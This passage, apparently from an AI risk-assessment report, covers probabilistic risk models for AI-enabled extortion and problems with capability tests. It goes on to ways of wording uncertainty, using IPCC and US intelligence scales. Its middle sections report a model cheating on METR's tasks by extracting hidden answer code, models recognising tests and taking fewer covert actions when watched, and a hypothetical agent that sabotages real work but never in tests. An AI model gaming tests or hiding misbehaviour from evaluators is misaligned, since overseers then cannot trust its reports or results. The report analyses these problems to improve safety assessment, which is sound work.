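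A full account of dependence soon requires too many estimates as a model grows. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is three for three parameters and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Touzet and colleagues also found that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence. The small-company ransomware model has ten factors, so its experts would have had to judge 45 correlations on top of their 50 values. Those correlations would be uncertain too, which Jackson and colleagues think could defeat the purpose of adding them and see as a reason to keep models small.

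An easier check is to run the simulation once with independent rates and once with rates that move together, and report both results. The true value should lie between them unless success at one stage tends to go with failure at another, for instance because a fast way into a network also alerts its defenders.

### Recording causes, or only orders of magnitude

The workshop paper also describes two other methods, each from a team led by one of its authors.

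Jackson's team uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Murray and colleagues also use one, mainly to represent a chain of attack stages. Jackson's network covers the wider system, including defences, and is meant to show whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a pause or an audit. It can represent different kinds of uncertainty separately. Its missing arrows also record assumptions about independence, which readers can then question.

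A Bayesian network can require a large number of probabilities. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten other yes-or-no quantities needs one probability for each combination of their values, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in total. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025. Their method uses the two-way search for scenarios described earlier, from an AI system to possible harms and back. Assessors document the assumptions behind each path and place the risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact figure. Murray and colleagues report that the suggested formula for likelihood multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the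 misuse causes harm. If assessors can place each of these only between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. A band that wide may not settle a decision, but giving an exact figure would hide how little the assessors know.

The extortion case has some past records and a clear chain of stages, so Murray and colleagues' detailed estimates may be worth the work. A Bayesian network would suit it better if one cause, such as a security product that most companies use, affected several stages. For a kind of attack that nobody has tried, broad bands with written assumptions are easier to defend.

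### What the range leaves out

The simulation covers uncertainty about the average loss, but not variation from year to year. If the assessors knew that each of the 20 attempts had exactly a 0.1 chance of success, the simulation would return two successes a year with no range, even though 12% of years would have none. It therefore can't estimate the chance that next year's losses will exceed a limit. That would require a two-level simulation, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension.

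Experts give a range for the average damage, but much of that average may come from a few enormous attacks, which are hard to judge by intuition. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total in these cases and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

They also assume that the model includes every route to success. Suppose attackers can enter a network by two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 20%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes they haven't listed, and a leak of 10% would raise the result to 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 50%. Murray and colleagues set all their leaks to zero for simplicity.

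Because of such gaps and missing scenarios, the participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current methods might in effect give lower bounds on risk. But a particular model's estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could get round every safeguard on the AI system and that defenders would not improve their methods, and both assumptions raise the estimate. An assessor should list each omission next to the range and say whether it probably raises or lowers the result.

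### Can language models stand in for experts?

The reasons for using simulated experts are mostly practical. One scenario can take a human expert up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm. In the cyber study, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

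They also made logical errors. Some predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. Humans made mistakes too. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

Agreement between the two groups would not show that either was right, because nobody knows the true values. Agreement among the simulated experts is even weaker evidence, because all five are profiles of one language model with the same training and may repeat a single opinion. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed, and that a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers.

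Assessors can still use simulated experts to find out which factors deserve the human experts' time. They should publish the two sets of estimates separately and should not narrow a range because the simulated experts agree.

### Testing the model against events

Assessors can test parts of their model without waiting for a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before controlled trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. If a trial result fell far outside the predicted range, they would know which stage of the model to revise.

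Crime data can also be used to test the team's models. One model predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, a criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. It would still be hard to link to any one level of AI ability, because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time. Finding no rise would be more informative. If a model predicted ten times the damage and records compiled in the same way showed no change, something in the model would need correcting.

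Assessors can check experts' ranges against one another in the meantime. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts accounted for disagreement much more than others. This tests only consistency, since the whole group could be wrong.

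Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and how much confidence it deserves. The participants thought modellers should update when new evidence appears rather than wait for the next scheduled review. In the extortion case, the list would include the assumption of 20 attempts a year, and a police report of 60 attempts in six months would be reason enough to run the model again.

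## When the tests themselves become unreliable

In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues use test scores to represent an AI system's ability, so a fault in the scores carries over into the estimated loss. Older frameworks for judging evidence rely on four assumptions about tests: assessors agree on what counts as a pass, a better system scores higher, the system doesn't react to being tested, and the result stays true long enough to use. All four assumptions hold less well for recent AI models.

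### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models do software work and reports the result as a *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, gives the same task to the model six times, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. One way to write such a curve is

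P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

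| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. An assessor who copied only the top row, even with its error bar, would miss most of the uncertainty. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes the estimate of 71, and the interval around 71 excludes the estimate of 11.3. Each interval covers the uncertainty from a limited sample of tasks and runs, but not the uncertainty about which scoring rule is right.

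More runs would not resolve this uncertainty. Suppose the developer in the extortion case tests its agent on a practice network 100 times. The agent takes over the network properly in 30 runs, exploits a bug in the test software in 40, and fails in 30. Its success rate is 30% if exploiting the bug counts as failure, 50% if the developer discards those 40 runs, and 70% if it counts as success. The exact 95% intervals are 21–40% for the 30% figure and 60–79% for the 70% figure. A thousand runs in the same proportions would narrow both intervals, but the estimates would still be 30% and 70%.

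The rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

The right rule depends on the claim. A company that wants dependable software should count cheating as failure. Criminals don't care about a tester's rules, and breaking into a test environment takes some of the same skills as breaking into a company. But a bug in the test may have no equivalent in the company, so counting every exploit as a success could overstate the threat. The assessors should choose a rule before testing and explain why it suits the claim. They should then report how many runs they flagged, how they found them, and what results the other rules would give. They should also keep the exact instructions, because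 METR thinks the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. An assessor who cites that conclusion should support it with this evidence, not with the 11.3-hour figure.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test is *saturated* when it no longer distinguishes stronger systems from weaker ones. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, because the failures put an upper limit on estimates of its ability.

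Few tasks hard enough to test the best models remained by 2026. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for short tasks. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

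Suppose a model passes all five of the longest tasks. Even if they were a random sample of such tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on them would run from 48% to 100%. The data don't show at what length the model would begin to fail, so any upper limit has to come from the assumed shape of the curve.

Assessors should record such a result as "at least 16 hours". In a simulation, they should use a range that starts at 16 hours and label its upper end as judgement, because using 16 as the best guess would treat the lowest supported value as the middle one. They also cannot call two models equal just because both reached the top of the test.

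Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks are too easy to measure only the 50% horizon, and that they leave plenty of room to measure success at 80% or 95%. With b set to 1 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula above gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Naam gives the same figure for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and 4 hours is well within METR's range. The objection is therefore correct, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model with unsupervised work. It matters less for misuse, because criminals who can try 20 times may do a lot of damage with a tool that works one time in ten. Very high reliability is also hard to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort it.

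The obvious remedy is harder tasks. METR released a new set in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

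Stronger models can still score higher on these tasks, but the scores depend on who judges them, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on the tasks to remain hard to establish. Long tests must also fit into the time before a release. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days.

METR has also tried a measure that does not reach a ceiling in the same way. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR asked six models to speed up a language-model training program that volunteers had already made very fast. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These results depend on an estimated human cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, which METR calls very uncertain because it came from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

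### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a levee under inspection, a language model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may then behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Because the question itself raises the possibility of a test, the study shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted.

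In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues placed OpenAI models in more than 180 test environments that gave them chances to break rules covertly, and read the models' written reasoning. Anti-scheming training cut the rate of covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested, and could not rule out that this effect explained part of the drop.

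By June 2026, METR had seen "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave no rate for this, so nobody can compare it with the 2025 figures. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection.

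More test runs can't distinguish an agent that never sabotages its users' work from one that does so only outside tests. Suppose the assessors assign a 50% probability that their agent never sabotages work, a 40% probability that it does so in 5% of tasks, both in tests and in real use, and a 10% probability that it does so in 5% of real tasks but never in a test.

| Sabotage-free test runs | Chance that it would sabotage real work |
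|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

The first hundred clean runs almost rule out the possibility that the agent behaves equally badly everywhere. Tests would come back clean under every remaining possibility, so further runs can't help distinguish between them. Uncertainty about which one is true belongs in the outer loop of a two-level simulation, and only a different kind of observation will reduce it.

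Results from more realistic tests are one such observation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR acknowledges: a computer scores the tasks, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have consequences. Removing these differences might make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and assessors could compare its behaviour in the artificial and realistic versions. But realistic tests cost more and are harder to score, and later models may recognise tests that current models don't.

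The entry should state whether anyone checked if the model recognised that it was being tested, how they checked, and in what share of runs they found that it had. It should report the results of those runs separately. If the model never mentions a test in its reasoning, the assessors should write "no signs found", because the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

### Measurements from real work

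Companies can avoid artificial tasks by measuring how their own staff use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

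The staff choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may change, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff gave agents equal numbers of the monitoring and coding tasks above, the overall success rate would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, although the agents had not improved at either.

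Naam uses companies' internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own experts may be several times faster. Assessors should therefore not compare the two kinds of time horizon directly. The usefulness of internal data also depends on the threat, since they are good evidence about AI speeding up AI research but poor evidence about extortion.

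Outsiders may also be unable to check the tests. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to redact, but readers must then rely on METR's judgement.

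### Giving evidence an expiry date

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covered the situation up to 15 July. The company released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, on 24 July. A reader who took the publication date as the date of the evidence would have been wrong by 30 days and would have assumed that the assessment covered Opus 5. Printing a coverage date prevents that mistake but doesn't make the evidence more recent.

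Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up became outdated just as quickly. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists estimates of at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR in early November. The last rise came from adding newer models to the data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Tests of public models could not have covered them. Since all three estimates fall within METR's interval, they don't prove that the pace rose in those weeks.

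Bengio, Clare and Prunkl added interim updates to the yearly International AI Safety Report because, as they explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, one report a year could not keep up. A fixed interval is still arbitrary. Assessors could instead work out how long a conclusion has before the trend overtakes it:

months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ upper end of the current estimate)

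Suppose they think criminals would need an agent with a 48-hour horizon to run a whole extortion campaign, and the upper end of their estimate for the best available agent is 24 hours. If horizons double every four months, the conclusion that no available agent can run such a campaign holds for only four months after the test. At the average pace from 2019 to 2025, which Cotra puts at a little less than two doublings a year, it would hold for slightly over six months. If the upper end were 66 hours, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the evidence would not have supported the conclusion even on the day of the test.

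The trend describes the best available models, which improve in jumps, so the assessors also need a list of events that make an entry expire early.

| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | All results from the old one |
| New tools, permissions or larger budgets for the agent | Tests done without them |
| A way round a safeguard | Every estimate that assumes the safeguard works |
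| Prompting methods that raise scores | Earlier low scores |
| An error in the test, such as the statistical mistake METR corrected in March 2026 | Every result that used it |
| An incident or new crime figures | The inputs they contradict |

A reassessment can reuse an earlier conclusion. METR carried over its conclusion about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it found no changes critical to risk in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. Other assessors can do the same if they record that they checked each of these points.

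Data collected after release can reveal what a test missed, and METR says OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use brought relevant incidents to light. For a catastrophic harm, such data may come too late. They also include only what somebody detects, and an extorted company may never learn that the attackers used an AI agent. If the developer gives its agent to 50 vetted customers for three months and sees no misuse, that result is evidence only about vetted customers. The assessors should give the finding its own expiry date, no later than the day anyone else gets access.

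## Wording the statement

Suppose the assessors in the extortion case write, "We have low confidence that criminals will use the agent." One reader will take this to mean that criminals probably won't use it, and may approve the release. Another will take it to mean that the assessors know too little to say, and may order more tests. Assessors can prevent this misunderstanding by using separate words for *likelihood* (how probable an outcome is) and *confidence* (how well the evidence and expert agreement support the judgement).

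### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate science. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings they choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. No level corresponds to a percentage. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and give no level of confidence.

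Likelihood terms do have percentages. The table sets them beside the terms that US intelligence agencies use.

| IPCC term | Range | US intelligence term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
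| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

A 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "unlikely" formally includes a chance of one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give a probability range instead of these words when they have enough information. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to say that nobody knows, because the phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%.

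The statements IPCC authors may make depend on what they know. If they know only the direction of a change, or only its order of magnitude, they give a level of confidence where they can. If they know a range, they also give a probability for it where possible. They may give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence in it is high or very high, and they can then leave the confidence unstated.

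That last rule would prevent most AI assessors from making a statement, because their evidence seldom justifies high confidence. The developer would still have to decide about the release.

*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, cites complaints that authors applied the scheme inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel calculates likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. "Likely" therefore shows only how well the evidence fits the claim under one of these methods, so readers need to know which one the authors used.

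The panel still appears to rely on the 2010 note for its seventh assessment. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a February workshop paper that the panel has not formally endorsed, cites the note as the source for confidence statements.

### The intelligence agencies' rule

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). Analysts at these agencies may state both a likelihood and a level of confidence, whatever the level, but never in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that assessments combining the two had confused senior officials.

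Under this rule, the assessors could not write "we judge with low confidence that a successful attack is unlikely". They could write: "A successful attack is unlikely (20–45%). Our confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody has tested the agent against the security product that most companies use." The reason is as important as the level, because two analysts could mean different things by "low". According to the National Intelligence University, all the analysts it describes gave most weight to the quality of their sources when setting a level, but only some also considered how many assumptions they had made or how hard the question was.

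ODNI also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgement. This would suit AI developers, who can often look for such signs before releasing a model.

### What readers take the words to mean

Defining a word precisely isn't enough if readers don't share the definition. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences containing the IPCC's terms and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could also look up the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

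| Term | Intended range | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |

Without numbers, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Errors were largest at the low end of the scale, where most statements about catastrophes belong.

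Access to the table of definitions hardly helped. Of the readers who had it, 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely within the panel's range, compared with 4.6% of those who didn't. An AI developer therefore can't rely on a glossary at the back of its document.

Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, but the median for "very unlikely" was still 17%. The wording of the sentences may have contributed, because the researchers had reworded four of them to balance the set, and one became a statement that heatwaves were "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so this double negative can't explain the whole gap.

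*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that found the same pattern well beyond Illinois, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing numbers beside the words raised the share of estimates for "very unlikely" that fell within the intended range from 16% to 32%.

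Budescu also wants the panel to move its thresholds closer to everyday usage. When his team derived thresholds from American readers' answers and tested them on Australian and British readers' answers, about 40% of the estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the panel's thresholds. This change might work for ordinary climate findings, but it would make statements about catastrophes worse, because people use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities, and the low end of the scale needs narrower ranges.

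The choice between "unlikely" and "a small possibility" also matters, even when readers attach similar numbers to both. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, 481 UK residents put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" at 19%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. When the wording was "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20% when it was "a small possibility". Readers of "unlikely" were also more than twice as likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues.

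In another experiment, a bare range of 10–33% drew attention to the possibility of the event, much as "a small probability" did. For a severe harm, assessors should prefer the number, or "a small chance" with the number beside it. They also have to say how much the experts agreed, because readers will otherwise guess this from the phrasing.

All these readers were members of the public judging statements about the climate. Executives and regulators may do better with statements about AI risks, but it isn't safe to assume so without testing the wording on them.

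### One word for one in 200 and one in a million

The IPCC's lowest band runs from 0 to 1%, like the food authority's, so it has the same weakness for catastrophes. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 500 at a probability of one in 200 and 0.1 at one in a million, yet both probabilities fall under "exceptionally unlikely". The US intelligence scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

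The nationwide cascade from the extortion case shows what assessors could write instead. They estimated its yearly risk at one in a million, but gave a 1% chance that their argument was flawed and the risk was really one in 1,000. The probability-weighted average was about 11 in a million.

| Form | Statement about the cascade | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Word from a scale | "Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" | Also covers risks about 900 times greater |
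| Frequency | "About 11 in a million a year" | Looks like a count of past events |
| Orders of magnitude | "Between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year" | Doesn't say which end is more plausible |
| Upper bound | "No more than about 1 in 90,000 a year" | Readers may take it for a best estimate or a guarantee |
| Chance of exceeding a limit | "A 1% chance that the yearly risk is above 1 in 10,000" | Doesn't say how far above |

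Frequencies are the easiest to compare, provided they have the same denominator and period. Readers can see the difference between "5,000 in a million" and "11 in a million" at once, whereas comparing "1 in 200" with "1 in 90,000" takes some arithmetic. The period matters because small yearly risks accumulate. A constant risk of 1 in 200 a year comes to about 5% over ten years. The assessors should write "we judge the risk to be" to avoid suggesting that anybody has counted cascades.

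Orders of magnitude suit experts who can't defend a finer estimate, but a wide band can mislead readers. A reader who considers each order of magnitude in the cascade's band equally plausible will get an average of about one in 7,000, 13 times the assessors' own figure. The assessors need to say where in the band they think the risk lies.

An upper bound is the right form when the evidence rules out high values but can't show how low the risk is. It should come with the probability that the true risk exceeds the bound, or a statement that the assessors can't estimate that probability.

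The last row of the table helps most with a decision because it compares the risk with a limit that somebody has already chosen. It also separates the frequency of the harm from the assessors' uncertainty about that frequency. For the cascade, the developer needs both this row and the average. For probabilities below 1%, the words on the common scales add nothing to the numbers and are best left out.

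### A complete entry

The chance of ordinary extortion is high enough to express clearly as a percentage. The entry below combines figures from earlier versions of the invented case. The developer's limit for a full release is a 10% chance of five or more successful attacks in a year.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | If the developer releases the agent to everyone, will criminal groups using it extort money from five or more companies? Attacks count even if the groups could have managed them without the agent. |
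| Time span | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Estimate | 21% that five or more companies pay; 79% that fewer do |
| Confidence | Low. The estimate depends on a guess about one security product. |
| Chance variation | If the agent can beat the product and groups make 30 attempts a year on average, they will average six successes. By luck alone, 29% of such years would still have fewer than five. |
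| Missing knowledge | Whether the agent can beat the product, which nearly all the target companies use (even odds). Whether attempts will average 10 or 30 a year (even odds). |
| Possible error in the argument | Early successes might attract many more criminals, which the calculation ignores. We put a 10% chance on this. It raises the estimate from 19% to 21%. |
| Pedigree of the most influential input | The even odds on the product score 1 for closeness, 1 for data, 1 for method, 0 for checking and 3 for currency, each out of 4. We extrapolated from a practice network that did not have the product. |
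| Not quantified | We assume that criminals use the agent alone. We do not know how combining it with other companies' tools would change the estimate. |
| Expiry date | 1 April 2027, four months after our last test, or sooner if we retrain the agent, give it new tools or learn of a way past the product |
| What would change the decision | Only vetted customers will have the agent until we have made ten realistic attempts against the product. Ten failures would lower the estimate to 4% and allow a full release. One success would raise it to 43%, and access would stay restricted. |

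The estimate takes only a few steps. If the product stops the agent, no attack succeeds. If it doesn't, one attempt in five succeeds, and the chance of five or more successes is 5% with an average of 10 attempts and 71% with an average of 30. These two figures average 38%. If early successes attract more criminals, the assessors think the chance would be 80%, so the allowance for this error gives

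0.9 × 38% + 0.1 × 80% ≈ 43%

Even odds that the agent can beat the product halve this to 21%.

A reviewer may think the even odds just mean that nobody knows. The entry lets that reviewer multiply the 43% by a different probability, and the result stays above the 10% limit unless the agent has less than about a 24% chance of beating the product. The developer can therefore defend the restriction without settling the exact odds.

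The estimate's time span is the whole of 2027, but its expiry date is in April because the assessors expect their evidence to support it only until then. They will have to make a new estimate at that point.

A more familiar wording is "Large-scale misuse of the agent for extortion is unlikely, although some uncertainty remains." This is accurate, since a probability of 21% counts as "unlikely" on the climate, food-safety and intelligence scales. But readers cannot tell from it that the probability is twice the developer's limit.

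The phrase "some uncertainty" also obscures that the chance is either zero or about 43%, depending on a single fact that ten trial attempts could largely establish. Readers also can't tell that the judgement rests on a guess that nobody outside the team has checked, or that it assumes criminals will use no other tools.

The sentence gives no number for "large-scale" and no period for "unlikely", so events could hardly prove it wrong. If six companies paid in 2027, its author could reply that six was not large-scale. The sentence also has no expiry date, so somebody could quote it in 2028 in support of a retrained agent that the assessors had never tested.

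## How frontier AI risk documents have stated uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

AI developers had no established way of stating uncertainty when they began publishing risk documents in 2023, and they have since tried several. In its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the danger from newly designed chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can't tell from the summary which doubts Anthropic meant, but the rest of the report describes them at length.

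### Caveats, levels and margins

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model. In the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI reported that outside testers had found the model "ineffective at autonomously replicating". OpenAI added that the testers could not train the model for the task and had not seen the final version, which was better at some of the skills involved. A reader can infer from these caveats that the test probably understated the danger, but not by how much.

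Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), which set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, handled uncertainty with a safety margin. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If the tests worked and ability grew with compute as expected, a model could not become dangerous between two tests. The margin allows for uncertainty about when a model will become dangerous, but not for the chance that a test misses an ability altogether.

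OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* followed in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity, and OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place. The levels describe what a model can do but don't record how certain the rating is, so a thoroughly tested model and a barely tested one could both be rated medium. OpenAI did acknowledge completeness uncertainty by promising to keep searching for kinds of catastrophic risk missing from its list.

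*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published by OpenAI in January 2024, reported a study of 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, some using only the internet and others using GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

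"At most" implies an upper limit, but a statistically non-significant result does not establish one. With 25 experts in each group, if scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the 95% interval around 0.88 would run from about −0.3 to 2.0. The upper end would be a fifth of the scale, and nobody had established how large a rise would be dangerous.

### Acting without proof

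In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model, although it had been for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

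Both companies described evidence that no longer showed their model was safe but did not show it was dangerous. This is epistemic uncertainty about whether the model has crossed a threshold. "Cannot rule out" is more useful than "low risk, with uncertainty" because it comes with a decision, but it gives no probability, so it could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. A company that requires 99% confidence to rule something out will also use the phrase much earlier than one that requires 80%.

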